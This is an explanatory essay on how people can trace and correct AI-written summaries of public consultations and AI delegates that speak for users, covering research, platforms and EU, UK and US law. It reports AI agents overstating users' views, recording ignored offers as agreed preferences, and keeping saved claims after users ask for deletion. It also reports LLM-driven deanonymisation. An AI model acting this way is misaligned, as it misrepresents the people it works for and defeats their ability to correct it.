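Whether a citation must be faithful as well as correct depends on what the council claims. If a councillor wants to know whether residents asked for a bus lane, a correct citation is enough, whichever of the three responses it points to. If the council tells the resident that her response shaped the summary, the citation must also be faithful. A campaign group could exploit unfaithful citations by copying phrases from a draft summary into new responses, which could then be cited for sentences the group had not influenced.

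Khan and Bhuyan also make a point that applies to removal tests. Researchers who edit an input and count how often the output changes should also measure how often it changes when the input stays the same. A model may word a clause differently each time it runs, and without this comparison, ordinary variation would look like an effect of the edit.

### Rules that anyone can rerun

Some of these problems disappear if the software selects people's own words instead of rewriting them. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, design such a system for deliberative polls in which people submit far more arguments than anyone can read. A published rule decides which arguments each voter sees. An argument's score is the number of people who endorsed it, plus a fraction of the endorsements of any argument it reinforces or rebuts. The fraction is one half in their example, in which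 a city asks whether to extend its night buses.

| Argument for night buses | Endorsements | Linked argument (endorsements) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers are stranded after 11 pm | 46 | None | 46 |
| Night buses reduce drink-driving crashes | 31 | Rebuts "the depot would be noisy" (9) | 35.5 |
| The city already owns the buses, so the extra cost is small | 12 | Rebuts "school repairs need the money" (39) | 31.5 |
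| Most shift workers have low incomes | 4 | Reinforces the point about stranded workers (46) | 27 |
| Fewer cars at night would cut emissions | 3 | None | 3 |

If there is room for two arguments on each side, voters see the ones about stranded workers and drink-driving. The person who wrote about emissions can work out that her argument is missing because it scored 3 and needed more than 35.5. Voters can change the shares and the number of arguments they see, and anyone with the same settings and data gets the same list. The rule doesn't use the text of an argument or the identity of its author. Syed and colleagues argue that a binding vote should use only selection methods that people can recompute and dispute in this way, even if an opaque system would choose better arguments.

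Tests of the rule used about 17,000 simulated runs and no human voters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rule's selections scored only about 0.03 lower for coverage of the available reasons than those of a benchmark that could read what each argument was about. But random selection covered the reasons about as well as the rule did, as long as every submission contained a real argument. The rule was better than random selection at putting a range of reasons near the top of the list, and the arguments it chose had 3.3 times as much endorsement.

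It worked less well against organised groups. When a quarter of the voters flooded the poll with arguments giving the same reasons, coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34. Giving more weight to links that many different people had made limited the fall to 0.44, still a large loss. A public rule lets everyone check that officials followed it, but it also favours popular arguments and lets campaign groups see exactly what to aim for. A council also cannot use the rule to find out what thousands of people think overall, so the rule would suit the run-up to a vote better than a consultation report.

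### What a trace reveals about its authors

The easiest way to make a summary traceable is to publish every response, but people may then be recognisable even if the council removes their names. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary AI tools with web search on Anthropic's published interviews with scientists, and linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, in some cases identifying the person interviewed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that matches pseudonymous online profiles using only their text. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, the system found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

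A response to the road consultation that mentions a wheelchair, a night shift at the hospital and a street near the route could easily identify its writer. Exact quotations add to the risk because anyone can search for the same words online. Zaghouani warns that detailed attribution may make people less candid, especially about sensitive subjects.

One of his remedies is tiered consent, which lets people decide who can see the links to their contributions. The resident might let the public see that someone asked for a bus lane and let an auditor read her full response, while only she could follow it through the whole process. This would give her a forward trace without exposing her, but other residents could no longer check her link. Zaghouani also recommends deleting data that nobody needs after the discussion and protecting published totals with differential privacy, which adds small random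 errors so that nobody can tell from the totals whether a particular person took part.

Mushkani suggests using pseudonyms, redacting sensitive details and storing the text outside the ledger, with only its hash inside. If the resident withdrew her response, the council could delete the text, and the hash would still show that an entry had existed. However, auditors cannot check text they cannot open. Pseudonyms also protect people less than they used to, since software can now identify people from what they write.

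In *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue*, Kang, Hughes and Roy (2024) compared two ways of disguising the speaker in a recorded comment, using software either to change her voice or to read her words in a synthetic voice. They looked at listeners' empathy and trust and at whether speakers felt heard, and found that changing the voice was especially suitable. Both methods hide how a person sounds but not the details of her story.

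### A trace too long to read

Even a complete public trace is useless if nobody checks it. At ten seconds each, the 20,951 quotations in the EU pipeline would take about 58 hours to read. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes a study in which readers answered questions about a summary and its source faster and more accurately when links connected individual phrases to the source, particularly when the summary contained invented claims. But the study covered only one kind of text, and its participants had questions to answer, whereas most visitors to the *Voice to Vision* website never opened the citations.

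Zaghouani therefore wants independent auditors to have access to the records and wants the results to be public. Auditors can work with samples. If they check 200 randomly chosen links and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%. To look for omissions, they have to sample responses instead of links. If a council had wrongly dropped 2% of the responses, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

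Sampling is much less likely to catch the loss of a rare view. If two people out of 5,000 ask for ramps and the summary ignores both, a sample of 150 responses has only about a 6% chance of including either of them. The council could publish a list of every response it did not use, with its reasons and without identifying details, as the planners did for the neighbourhood plan. The list would be much shorter than the full record, but it would not include the resident who wants a bus lane, because her response has a link. Only a comparison with her original words would show that the condition is missing.

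## How can people correct what was said in their name?

The resident who wants a bus lane could spot the missing condition in seconds if someone showed her the summary. The effect of her correction depends on when she sees it. Before anyone has used the summary, the council can correct it with almost no effort. During a discussion, a correction can change what the group goes on to agree. Afterwards, people may already have acted on the error.

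### Checking in the room

Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a blog post by a consultation specialist, describes Dembrane, a tool made by a Dutch start-up. People at a meeting scan a QR code and record their small-group conversations on their phones. The software transcribes the conversations and can produce an analysis while everyone is still there to challenge it. If the analysis lists the resident's table as opposed to the road, she can mention the bus lane before the result reaches the council.

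The company claims almost 3,000 projects and about 6,000 hours of recorded dialogue in two years. These self-reported figures measure use, but they don't show how many mistakes participants caught or whether the software handled their corrections properly.

Bridge's *An AI assistant for group discussions* (2026) gives a user's more mixed account. It describes a trial by Ukrainian organisers, who received a discount from the company. The tool saved people from taking notes, and its results became more nuanced the more often the organisers returned to it during the discussion. But the organisers had written instructions that favoured majority opinions, and minority views got lost. They concluded that minority views need a separate instruction. Asking the group to check the results may not be enough to recover these views, because a lone dissenter has to object in front of everyone else.

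He, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, measured a narrower kind of correction, which fixes errors about who said what. Their software shows people a short summary of the last few remarks. If the summary attributes Rosa's warning to Sara, for example, anyone can say so aloud. The software reassigns the remark to Rosa and can keep the clip as an extra sample of her voice.

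They tested this on recordings of 16 meetings, with a language model playing the participants who notice errors. The share of speech credited to the wrong person fell from 22.1% to 10.4%. Part of that drop came from dividing the recordings into shorter pieces, which cut the share to 17.3% before any corrections. With corrections but without the new voice samples, it was 17.7%. Corrections therefore helped mostly by preventing later mistakes in the same meeting.

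Three of the researchers also tried a simpler version themselves. In 51 minutes of conversation they made 13 corrections, which took a median of 18.5 seconds each and 7.8% of the total time. The software recognised only nine of them as corrections. If corrections took the same share of a two-hour meeting, residents would spend about nine minutes correcting who said what, not counting any time spent checking what the remarks meant. Ordinary residents might be slower, or might not make corrections at all.

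### Criticising a group statement

The Habermas Machine builds feedback into the discussion. Each participant writes an opinion. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The software combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule Habermolt also uses, to choose what to show the group.

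*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes how groups of four or five people in the experiments rated and ranked four drafts, then wrote critiques of the winner. The machine used the critiques and the original opinions to write four revised drafts. Participants ranked these, then chose between the first winner and the top revised draft. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

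Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published the original study in 2024. It had more than 5,700 participants, and according to Zaghouani, just over 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Revised statements won more approval than first drafts, and groups became less divided. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

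The extra weight may arise because people who are satisfied with a draft have little to criticise. If four members of a group like a draft and the fifth does not, most of the new material comes from the fifth. This helps minorities be heard, but it also gives people a reason to criticise a statement that already reports their views correctly.

Criticising a group statement differs from correcting a false report of one's own view. If the resident writes that the draft leaves out the bus lane, the machine may or may not add it, and either could be fair because the statement belongs to the whole group. Jarrett and colleagues found that the mediator tends to disregard unusual criticisms. The resident's opinion is in her own words, so it shouldn't misreport her, but she cannot change it once she has submitted it for that round.

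The machine does attribute a predicted ranking of the drafts to her. If the model treats "I oppose the road unless it includes a bus lane" as plain opposition, it will predict that she prefers "build no road" to "build the road with a bus lane". The draft she would like best may then never reach her, and she would have no way of knowing.

In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, some of the original researchers doubt that any model will ever predict people's preferences perfectly, and warn that predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English or another language. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions in real time, or having the system ask a question when it is unsure. These changes would come much closer to letting people correct what the machine attributes to them. The resident couldn't sensibly check a ranking of 32 drafts,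 but she could check which ones the model had placed first and last for her.

Errors are harder to catch in larger groups, because nobody can easily tell whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions rests on views that no participant expressed. The researchers propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the ten clusters' statements. This would produce 111 statements, but each resident would need to read only the three from her table, her cluster and the full group. However, a condition that a resident restored to her table's statement could still disappear in either of the two later rounds.

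The researchers also worry that people could misstate their opinions to steer the result, and they don't know whether participants would act in good faith when the political stakes are real. Zaghouani reports Alessandro Volpe's more basic objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in a discussion. Better wording won't satisfy the resident if she thinks the group has no common ground.

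### Why did only eight users revise an opinion?

On Habermolt, a user corrects her agent after it has spoken for her, often without her knowledge. She can change the agent's memory, opinions, rankings and proposed statements herself. She can edit an opinion by hand, ask the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it. By contrast, a resident whose views are misreported in a council's summary needs an official to agree to the correction, or an independent review if the official refuses.

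Once a week, the platform emails each user about one recent action, with a link to the page where they can revise it. A language model picks the action by scoring each unreviewed one for the risk that it misrepresents the user. But the score is based on the agent's own memory of the user. If that memory wrongly records the resident as simply opposed to the road, a contribution that repeats the error will get a low risk score.

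Low and colleagues report that only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents had ever revised one. They also report that 82% of opinions had never changed. Agents, rather than people, may have made some of the changes to the other 18%, because agents can update opinions during their regular checks. Each agent had only one ranking on record per discussion, so there is no sign that users corrected rankings.

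A few users told their agents what was wrong. The platform recorded 15 correction requests in 12 exchanges, about half of them after a one-off email that pointed people to risky contributions. Several users thought the agent had overstated their view. One changed "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" in a description of AI, and "always" became "generally", with narrow exceptions. Others wanted the agent to add a second consideration, much as the resident would want the mention of her bus lane restored. These complaints are unsurprising, since the agents have instructions not to hedge. Another user objected to the style: "I don't even know what this is saying."

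Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with a saved revision. In two of those nine, the user had substantially changed the agent's rewrite by hand. In the other three exchanges, the user gave up. One of these users had objected that central planning failed in the Soviet Union, and the agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government.

The 83 users who never revised anything may have been satisfied, may not have looked, or may have found revising too much trouble. Researchers face the same uncertainty when they invite interviewees to check their transcripts. Response rates differed widely across *Interviewee Transcript Review*, *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression* and *Differentiated instruction in EFL classrooms*, a study of language teachers in Türkiye.

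| Study | People invited | Took part in the check | Asked for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interviewee Transcript Review* | 51 | 22 | 16 |
| *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression* | 31 | 7 | 4 |
| *Differentiated instruction in EFL classrooms* | 20 | 20 | 2 |

Most people in the first study didn't reply, but nearly three-quarters of those who did wanted changes, so silence was poor evidence of satisfaction. All the teachers replied, and 90% were content. Some changes in the first study added new thoughts instead of fixing errors. Still, a transcript records a person's own words and should need less correction than an opinion an agent composed.

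Habermolt's records give each explanation some support. Over 22 days, 13 users took 48 actions in response to their agents' work. Some of these were approvals, so some users checked the work and were happy with it. But users may not know about most of the discussions their agents join, which makes inattention likely. The three abandoned exchanges show that the effort required, or a bad rewrite, put off at least a few users.

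The platform could learn more by showing each user in a random sample one opinion it had stated in their name and asking them to tap "this is my view" or "this isn't". If many of the silent users tapped "this isn't", there had been errors they hadn't reported. If most of them ignored the request, even though it took only one tap, inattention would be the better explanation for their silence.

### A mistake or a change of mind?

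Suppose the resident's agent wrote that she opposes the road, and she edits this to say she supports it if it includes a bus lane. If the agent misread her interview, its earlier contributions were false when it made them, and anyone who relied on them should hear about the error. If she has since met the shopkeeper and changed her mind, the earlier contributions were accurate and should stand, with their dates. Habermolt receives the same new text in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a correction from a change of mind.

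Low and colleagues suggest asking users at that moment to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". This would take one tap, but two options may be too few. If the council adds a bus lane to the plan, the resident will now support the road although her view has not changed. An agent that had recorded that her support depended on a bus lane could infer this without asking her. If it had recorded only "opposes the road", its memory was incomplete from the start, but she had no reason to notice until the plan changed.

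The system must also decide how long a correction should last. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that distinguishes instructions about the memory from corrections people make in passing during a task. It also tries to recognise requests that apply only to the current task, so that "keep it short this time" doesn't shorten every later response. Picking up passing corrections saves the user from repeating them, but the system has to make another guess about what the user meant.

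People notice when such guesses are wrong. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), which covers people's experiences with AI companions, one participant wanted the AI to forget a temporary mood within a week. Another complained that it treated them as "introverted" in every situation, though they were sometimes outgoing. A delegate could similarly mistake an angry remark about one roadworks scheme for lasting opposition to all such schemes.

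### The same error in forty discussions

When users correct an opinion on Habermolt, the change mostly reaches the agent's memory, and future contributions should then be right, but the old ones stay as they were. If the agent has called the resident a plain opponent in forty discussions, she has to find and revise all forty, which would take 80 minutes at two minutes each. The weekly email highlights one action at a time, so covering all forty would take at least forty weeks, even if the agent joined no more discussions. Low and colleagues point out that the burden grows with the agent's activity, so the people who rely most on their agents have the most to correct.

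They propose replacing the memory, now one block of free text, with separate entries, each linked to the contributions it shaped. The resident's entry could contain her view, its condition, the date of the interview and a list of the forty discussions. When she corrected the entry, the platform could immediately mark all forty contributions as disputed.

Rewriting them all automatically would be risky. Perhaps thirty state that she opposes the road, while ten make a point about traffic that she still accepts. The platform could show her a few proposed rewrites and apply the rest only once she was satisfied with those. Even then, a revised opinion would help only if people who had read the old one learned of the change.

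Users also have to be able to find their agent's memory. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues for letting people inspect and edit it, and for rules that stop developers from hiding these controls deep in a settings menu.

### When the memory is wrong from the start

Neat entries don't help if the agent writes down something its user never agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 160 invented situations. In one, an assistant offers to accept invitations automatically whenever the user is free. In one version, the user agrees. In another, she ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. When a colleague invites her to a party months later, the assistant should accept for her only if she agreed to the offer, and otherwise ask her.

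The researchers counted an agent as right only if it handled both versions correctly. Across four models and several kinds of memory, the best combination did this in 23% of cases. When the models had the whole conversation, the best result was 14%. Two complete personal agents recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored offers they stored as confirmed information or facts about the user. A delegate could similarly suggest that the resident opposed the road, then record this as her view even though she had changed the subject.

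Agents also lost track of some corrections. When a user had agreed to one arrangement and later replaced it with another, agents with the full conversation responded appropriately 74% of the time, compared with 40% to 59% for agents that relied on one of four memory systems. The models were small, fast versions, so the strongest current models may do better.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in agents that write notes for their own later use. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave a user's claim more authority than the user had, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled preference. This resembles the overstatement that Habermolt's users complained about.

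They also compared ways to undo the claim's effects, using one model in two agent systems. The table shows how often later answers on the same subject still relied on the claim after two turns of correction.

| What the user did | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| Took the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| Asked the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
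| Told the agent to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

The differences look small partly because the later questions often led to the same answer even without the saved claim. When the agents had saved nothing, their answers still relied on the claim in 30.0% and 32.6% of runs. Asking the agent to change its note therefore removed most of the effect that correction could remove, while only taking the claim back removed much less. But in a related test, about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two turns of requests to correct or delete them. A user who asks for a deletion should be able to check that it happened.

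The agents in this experiment should have questioned most of the claims, whereas a delegate is supposed to rely on what its user believes. The advice to treat every note as unverified would suit a delegate badly, because it would have to keep asking its user about settled questions. A strong instruction not to save the claim worked about as well as two turns of editing. A sensible version of that instruction for a delegate would be to save a view only with the user's own words beside it.

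### How much attention can a delegate ask for?

Chen and colleagues tested a remedy in which software does most of the checking. For each arrangement, the software records who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and what she said. Before an action with serious consequences, the software checks this record and looks for anything it missed in the original conversation. With the full conversation available, one model's agent handled both versions properly in 56% of cases, up from 6%, and another's did so in 49%, up from 13%. Despite this large improvement, the agents still got about half the cases wrong.

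Of the proposed remedies, a structured memory requires the least work from the user. She needs to read an entry only when something has gone wrong, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Checking a ledger with hundreds of entries would be as tiresome as checking the forty discussions.

Low and colleagues also suggest asking users to review contributions while they are on the platform, emailing them more often, and alerting them when an action carries a high risk of misrepresentation. Asking on the platform takes little effort but misses people who never visit. More frequent emails reach those people but are easy to overlook among their other messages. Nobody in *Before Bringing It Up* argued against being asked before the AI used a memory, but its researchers caution that this doesn't mean people want to be asked every time.

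Asking users to confirm each opinion before their agent states it prevents errors from spreading, and this would be practical at Habermolt's present scale. Its agents have contributed about 15 opinions each, so a user who took half a minute to read and approve each one would need less than eight minutes in total. If her agent joined 300 discussions, she would need two and a half hours and would probably start approving opinions without reading them.

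It makes sense to ask users to confirm only the statements that matter. A platform could require confirmation before a binding vote, before an opinion goes to officials, or when the agent has never asked its user about the subject. Fixed rules like these are safer than a risk score based on the agent's memory, because they still work when the memory is wrong. When the agent knows little about the user's views on a subject, a short interview may be a better use of the user's time than a request to approve a guess.

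The designers must also decide what happens if she doesn't answer. If the agent stays silent, she is left out of the discussion because she was busy, which is perhaps why she wanted a delegate. If it speaks anyway, it treats her silence as agreement. Chen and colleagues report that in a collection of real chatbot conversations, users didn't take up 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41% only implicitly, so agents can't rely on getting explicit approval. In an ordinary discussion, the platform could publish the opinion labelled "unconfirmed" and the council could count such opinions separately, but in a binding vote the agent should abstain.

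## Who should hear an appeal, and what should it be able to change?

If officials refuse to put the resident's missing condition back into the council's summary, she has to appeal to someone else. The appeal's value depends on who hears it, and on whether that person can change the method used to produce the summary as well as her own entry.

### A credible second look

Officials might tell her that the summary is accurate overall, and they might be right. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that good performance does not give anyone the authority to decide. Social media companies let far more people publish, yet the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, and he thinks people accept power more readily when institutions they recognise make the rules, when they can follow the reasons,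 and when they can get a credible review of a decision.

For a review to be credible, people must know they can appeal and find it easy to do so. The reviewer must be impartial, meet short published deadlines, and have guaranteed access to the records, including information about the model where the case depends on it. The reviewer then explains the result in terms of published criteria and corrects what went wrong. Abiri also wants a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rules that changed because of them.

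The power to change rules matters a great deal to the resident. Suppose 1,000 people answered the road consultation, and the software labelled 480 responses "agree" and 520 "disagree", with no label for conditional support. A reviewer who could change only her entry would have to swap one wrong label for another. A reviewer who could add a category might find that 100 of the 520 would support the road if it had a bus lane. The council would then have 480 supporters, 100 conditional supporters and 420 opponents, so a majority would accept a road with a bus lane if the original supporters don't mind one. An official could reread all 520 responses in under nine hours, at a minute each.

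Abiri warns that some appeals are just for show. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has made Meta more open, but it depends on Meta for data and for action on its findings. Even a perfect appeal process would show only that Meta applies its rules fairly, and people could still ask why Meta gets to make those rules. A company that runs AI delegates lacks the authority that a council gets from elections and has only what its users give it.

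Much of the evidence that appeals increase acceptance comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's work on procedural justice. People accept unwelcome decisions more readily if the authority listens, treats them with respect and explains itself. Abiri argues that the same applies to AI but does not test it. The register of outcomes would be a better check on appeals than a satisfaction survey, since people can feel heard even when their appeal changes nothing.

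### Four tiers of challenge

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme for cities, with four tiers. Mushkani, who also designed the Participation Ledger, worked with residents and community organisations in Montréal on software that rates streets and generates pictures of public spaces. In one exercise, people compared pairs of AI-generated pictures, and 1,100 of the 2,100 comparisons favoured neither. Mushkani takes such results as a reason to record disagreement instead of averaging it away, and to let residents challenge what the software produces.

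| Tier | What a resident can challenge | What the challenge can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correction | Inaccurate documents or public statements about the system | Corrected text |
| Challenge to an output | A particular result, such as a map or score | A review of the data and their interpretation, then a public correction or a new way of combining or displaying results |
| Challenge to a use | Use for a purpose the city never approved | A pause while someone investigates |
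| Challenge to the whole system | Systematic harm | An audit, a fresh decision on whether and how to use the system, or a review that could end its use |

An independent office would hear appeals and could order audits. The project team would deal with problems within the system's approved purpose, and a departmental office would check that it followed the rules. A standing panel of 12 to 18 residents would meet every three months and could recommend that the city pause, revise or withdraw a system. A council committee would approve major changes.

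No city has yet applied this framework to a full cycle of buying a system, using it, handling complaints and retiring it. Mushkani acknowledges this and says the framework is valid only if its procedures can change an institution's decision. A shorter paper, *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026), likewise treats pausing, revising and decommissioning as remedies a city must be able to use. Neither work covers consultation summaries, but the framework's tiers can be applied to them fairly easily.

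### Where the resident would get stuck

The resident would probably begin with an email asking for an informal correction. But she has to know about the error first, and she can't find it in the published report, which contains only totals. If the council lets her see how her response was labeled, an official could fix the entry that afternoon. The official could also ignore her, because this informal tier, as Mushkani describes it, doesn't require a written reason or set a deadline.

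She should do better by challenging the output, because a reviewer can compare her response with its label, and she needs little evidence beyond the link between the two. Mushkani's remedies include changing how a system combines results, which would allow a new category for conditional support. But if she wins and the reviewer can only recommend this change, the council may correct her entry and leave the other 99 conditional supporters among the opponents.

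Her challenge to how the council used the totals would depend on what the council had promised. Mushkani wants every system to have a charter that lists its permitted and forbidden uses. If the charter forbids officials to present the totals as a measure of public support, she can ask for a pause when they do. If it says only that the tool will "inform councillors about residents' views", the council has kept to the charter, even though the information was wrong.

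To challenge the whole system, she would need evidence of systematic harm, but she knows of only one error. The other 99 people may never have seen their labels. An audit could find them, but under the scheme she can't trigger one without evidence of a pattern. The council could solve this by checking a sample whenever a reviewer confirms an error that is likely to recur. If the reviewer read 100 of the 520 "disagree" responses and found 19 with conditions, the total among all 520 would probably be between 60 and 140.

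Withdrawing the software would protect people in later consultations but would not correct the record for this road. The four tiers also don't cover what should happen if councillors have already cancelled the road because most residents seemed to oppose it. The reviewer should be able to send them the corrected summary and require them to state publicly whether they would still make the same decision. That would be excessive for one wrong label in 1,000, but reasonable for an error that hid a possible majority. The decision about the road should stay with the councillors.

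These disputes need different reviewers. Any competent official who did not work on the summary can check whether a label matches a response. If the council rejects the complaint or defends its categories, the case should go to an ombudsman or another body that the council does not control. A panel of residents would be better suited to judging whether a paragraph describes a disagreement fairly, since there is no correct answer for an expert to look up.

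### What the law gives her

If the resident lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her the most direct help. Organisations must keep personal data accurate, and she can have wrong data corrected and incomplete data completed, including an entry that leaves out her "unless". The council normally has one month to respond. It must pass the correction on to anyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the council refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority. The GDPR therefore already provides much of Abiri's second look for her own entry.

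Her opinion counts as her personal data if the council can identify her. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025) describes a case about former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. They had commented on a preliminary decision about compensation, and an EU agency sent some of their comments to Deloitte under codes instead of names. The Court of Justice of the EU held that personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the people who express them, but that coded comments are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify who wrote them.

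The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which largely mirror the GDPR. It suggests that the resident should send her request to the council, because the software supplier may not know who she is. The court also held that the agency's duty to inform people applied when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them. A council that plans to send responses to a supplier should therefore tell people when it collects them. If the consultation was anonymous, the resident may have to help the council find her response before she can use her rights.

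The right to correction covers data about a resident, such as the label on her response. It probably doesn't cover the sentence "Most residents oppose the road", which identifies nobody. She could therefore win her case without changing the published summary. A simulation of "residents like her" is usually even harder to challenge under this right, because its output describes an imaginary person.

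The GDPR gives extra protection to political opinions, which organisations may process only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. It is debatable whether a view on one road counts as a political opinion, but an AI delegate's notes on its owner's politics surely would. These rules limit who can hold and use the information, but they don't require anyone to summarise a person's opinion well. They would help someone whose response a council reused to build a simulation, as would the GDPR's general rule against using data for purposes incompatible with the original one.

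Two other European rights are of little use to her. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The software labelled her response automatically, but the label has no such effect on her, and councillors made the decision about the road. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The Act does not list sorting consultation responses as a high-risk use, and an explanation would not give her the correction she wants.

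Recent amendments change little for her. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the reform mostly provided more time. The Act's transparency rules still took effect in August 2026. They require a body that publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest to disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. That exception would cover most councils that check their summaries.

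The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR itself. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their position. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. They then still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing rights continued to apply.

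Under British law, she has a different route. Britain has kept similar rules on accuracy and correction, though a 2025 act relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions. Its public bodies must also conscientiously consider consultation responses, under principles that date from a 1985 case and that the Supreme Court endorsed in 2014. The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* argues that a public body fails to do this if it relies on an AI summary that misstates or omits what people said.

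That probably goes too far when a summary leaves out a single condition, since councillors have always relied on imperfect summaries. The argument is stronger if the summary left out 100 people's views that bore directly on the decision. British public bodies must also consider how their decisions affect disabled people and other protected groups, so omitting a request for ramps could be a separate breach. The Institute sells training in this area, but its advice to check AI summaries against the responses and record the checks is sensible.

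A court can cancel a decision and make the council decide again. However, the resident would normally have to apply promptly and within three months, or six weeks for many planning decisions, and she could face large legal costs. Even if she won, the council could consider the responses properly and reach the same decision.

In the United States, federal agencies must consider public comments on most proposed rules, and courts require them to answer the significant ones. A comment is significant, roughly, if it raises a point that, if correct, would call for changing the rule. The duty doesn't cover a city council's decision about a road, although state or local law may impose something similar. It is a useful model because it depends on the argument, not on how many people make it. An agency may have to answer a single well-supported comment, but may need to answer 10,000 copies of a letter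 only once. If the agency's software filed a strong objection under a vague heading, the agency could fail to answer it and lose in court.

### Who may object for a group?

Some errors are visible only across many responses. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines a state that receives 15,000 responses about healthcare in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many Spanish speakers worry about care for undocumented residents, but the summary puts their concern under "access and affordability". It also reports agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure" when people were split between rural clinics and urban hospitals. A Spanish speaker who found her own response under "access and affordability" might think the label was fair enough.

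An organisation that reads all the responses could spot a pattern of misrepresentation. The GDPR lets people ask a non-profit body to complain on their behalf, but that doesn't help people who don't know they have been misrepresented. A council could let anyone report a possible error in how it describes a group. An organisation reporting an error would not need the group's permission, because the reviewer can check the claim against the responses.

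Writing replacement text requires more authority, so the council should put new wording to the people who raised the point, or to a random sample of them if there are too many. Weinberg wants organisers to return every AI summary to participants for checking before it reaches decision-makers.

When members of a group can't agree with the majority on a common text, the remedy could be a minority statement, a short passage in their own words beside the main finding. Mushkani proposes a similar "disagreement log" that records who disagrees, why, and what follows for the decision. With a minority statement, the council doesn't have to decide who is right or find a phrase vague enough for everyone. In Weinberg's example, supporters of rural clinics could explain why the clinics should come first, and supporters of urban hospitals could reply.

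A minority statement can't correct a wrong count. If 100 conditional supporters are counted as opponents, the council needs to correct the total, because adding a paragraph about bus lanes would leave the false majority in place. Minority statements are also easy to drop when someone shortens a report, as happened to much of the scepticism in Canada's consultation. The council should therefore mention the disagreement wherever it publishes the main finding. Weinberg would go further and bar any tool that independent tests show to be worse than human analysts at preserving rare and dissenting views.

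### How organisations resist

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. The challengers included affected individuals, campaign groups, trade unions and regulators. The paper identifies six ways in which organisations resisted, each of which could plausibly occur in the road consultation.

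| Form of resistance | A case in the study | What the council might say |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity | "The supplier's model chose the label." |
| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas stressed that some people got more home care, though nearly half had large cuts | "It's one response out of 1,000." |
| Restricting challenges | Arkansas argued that people had to use its internal appeals before going to court | "You must first request an informal correction." |
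| Defending the algorithm | Boris Johnson called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" | "The tool agrees with our analysts." |
| Keeping details secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret | "The instructions are commercially confidential." |
| Conceding a little or delaying | Idaho had still not fully carried out a 2017 settlement by 2026 | "We'll fix it in the next consultation." |

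The Arkansas argument about internal appeals failed in court, but it shows how a helpful procedure can become an obstacle. If the council made the resident go through Mushkani's four tiers in order, the deadline for going to court could pass before she finished. She should be able to start at whichever tier fits her complaint.

In Idaho, people with disabilities could not examine the formula that cut their care budgets. They argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and won a settlement that required a new system. Houston teachers used a similar argument against software that rated their work. Pi and colleagues recommend this approach because it keeps the dispute away from technical accuracy, about which the organisation has most of the information. The resident could argue that the council refused to compare her words with its label, which is easier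 to prove than a general fault in the model.

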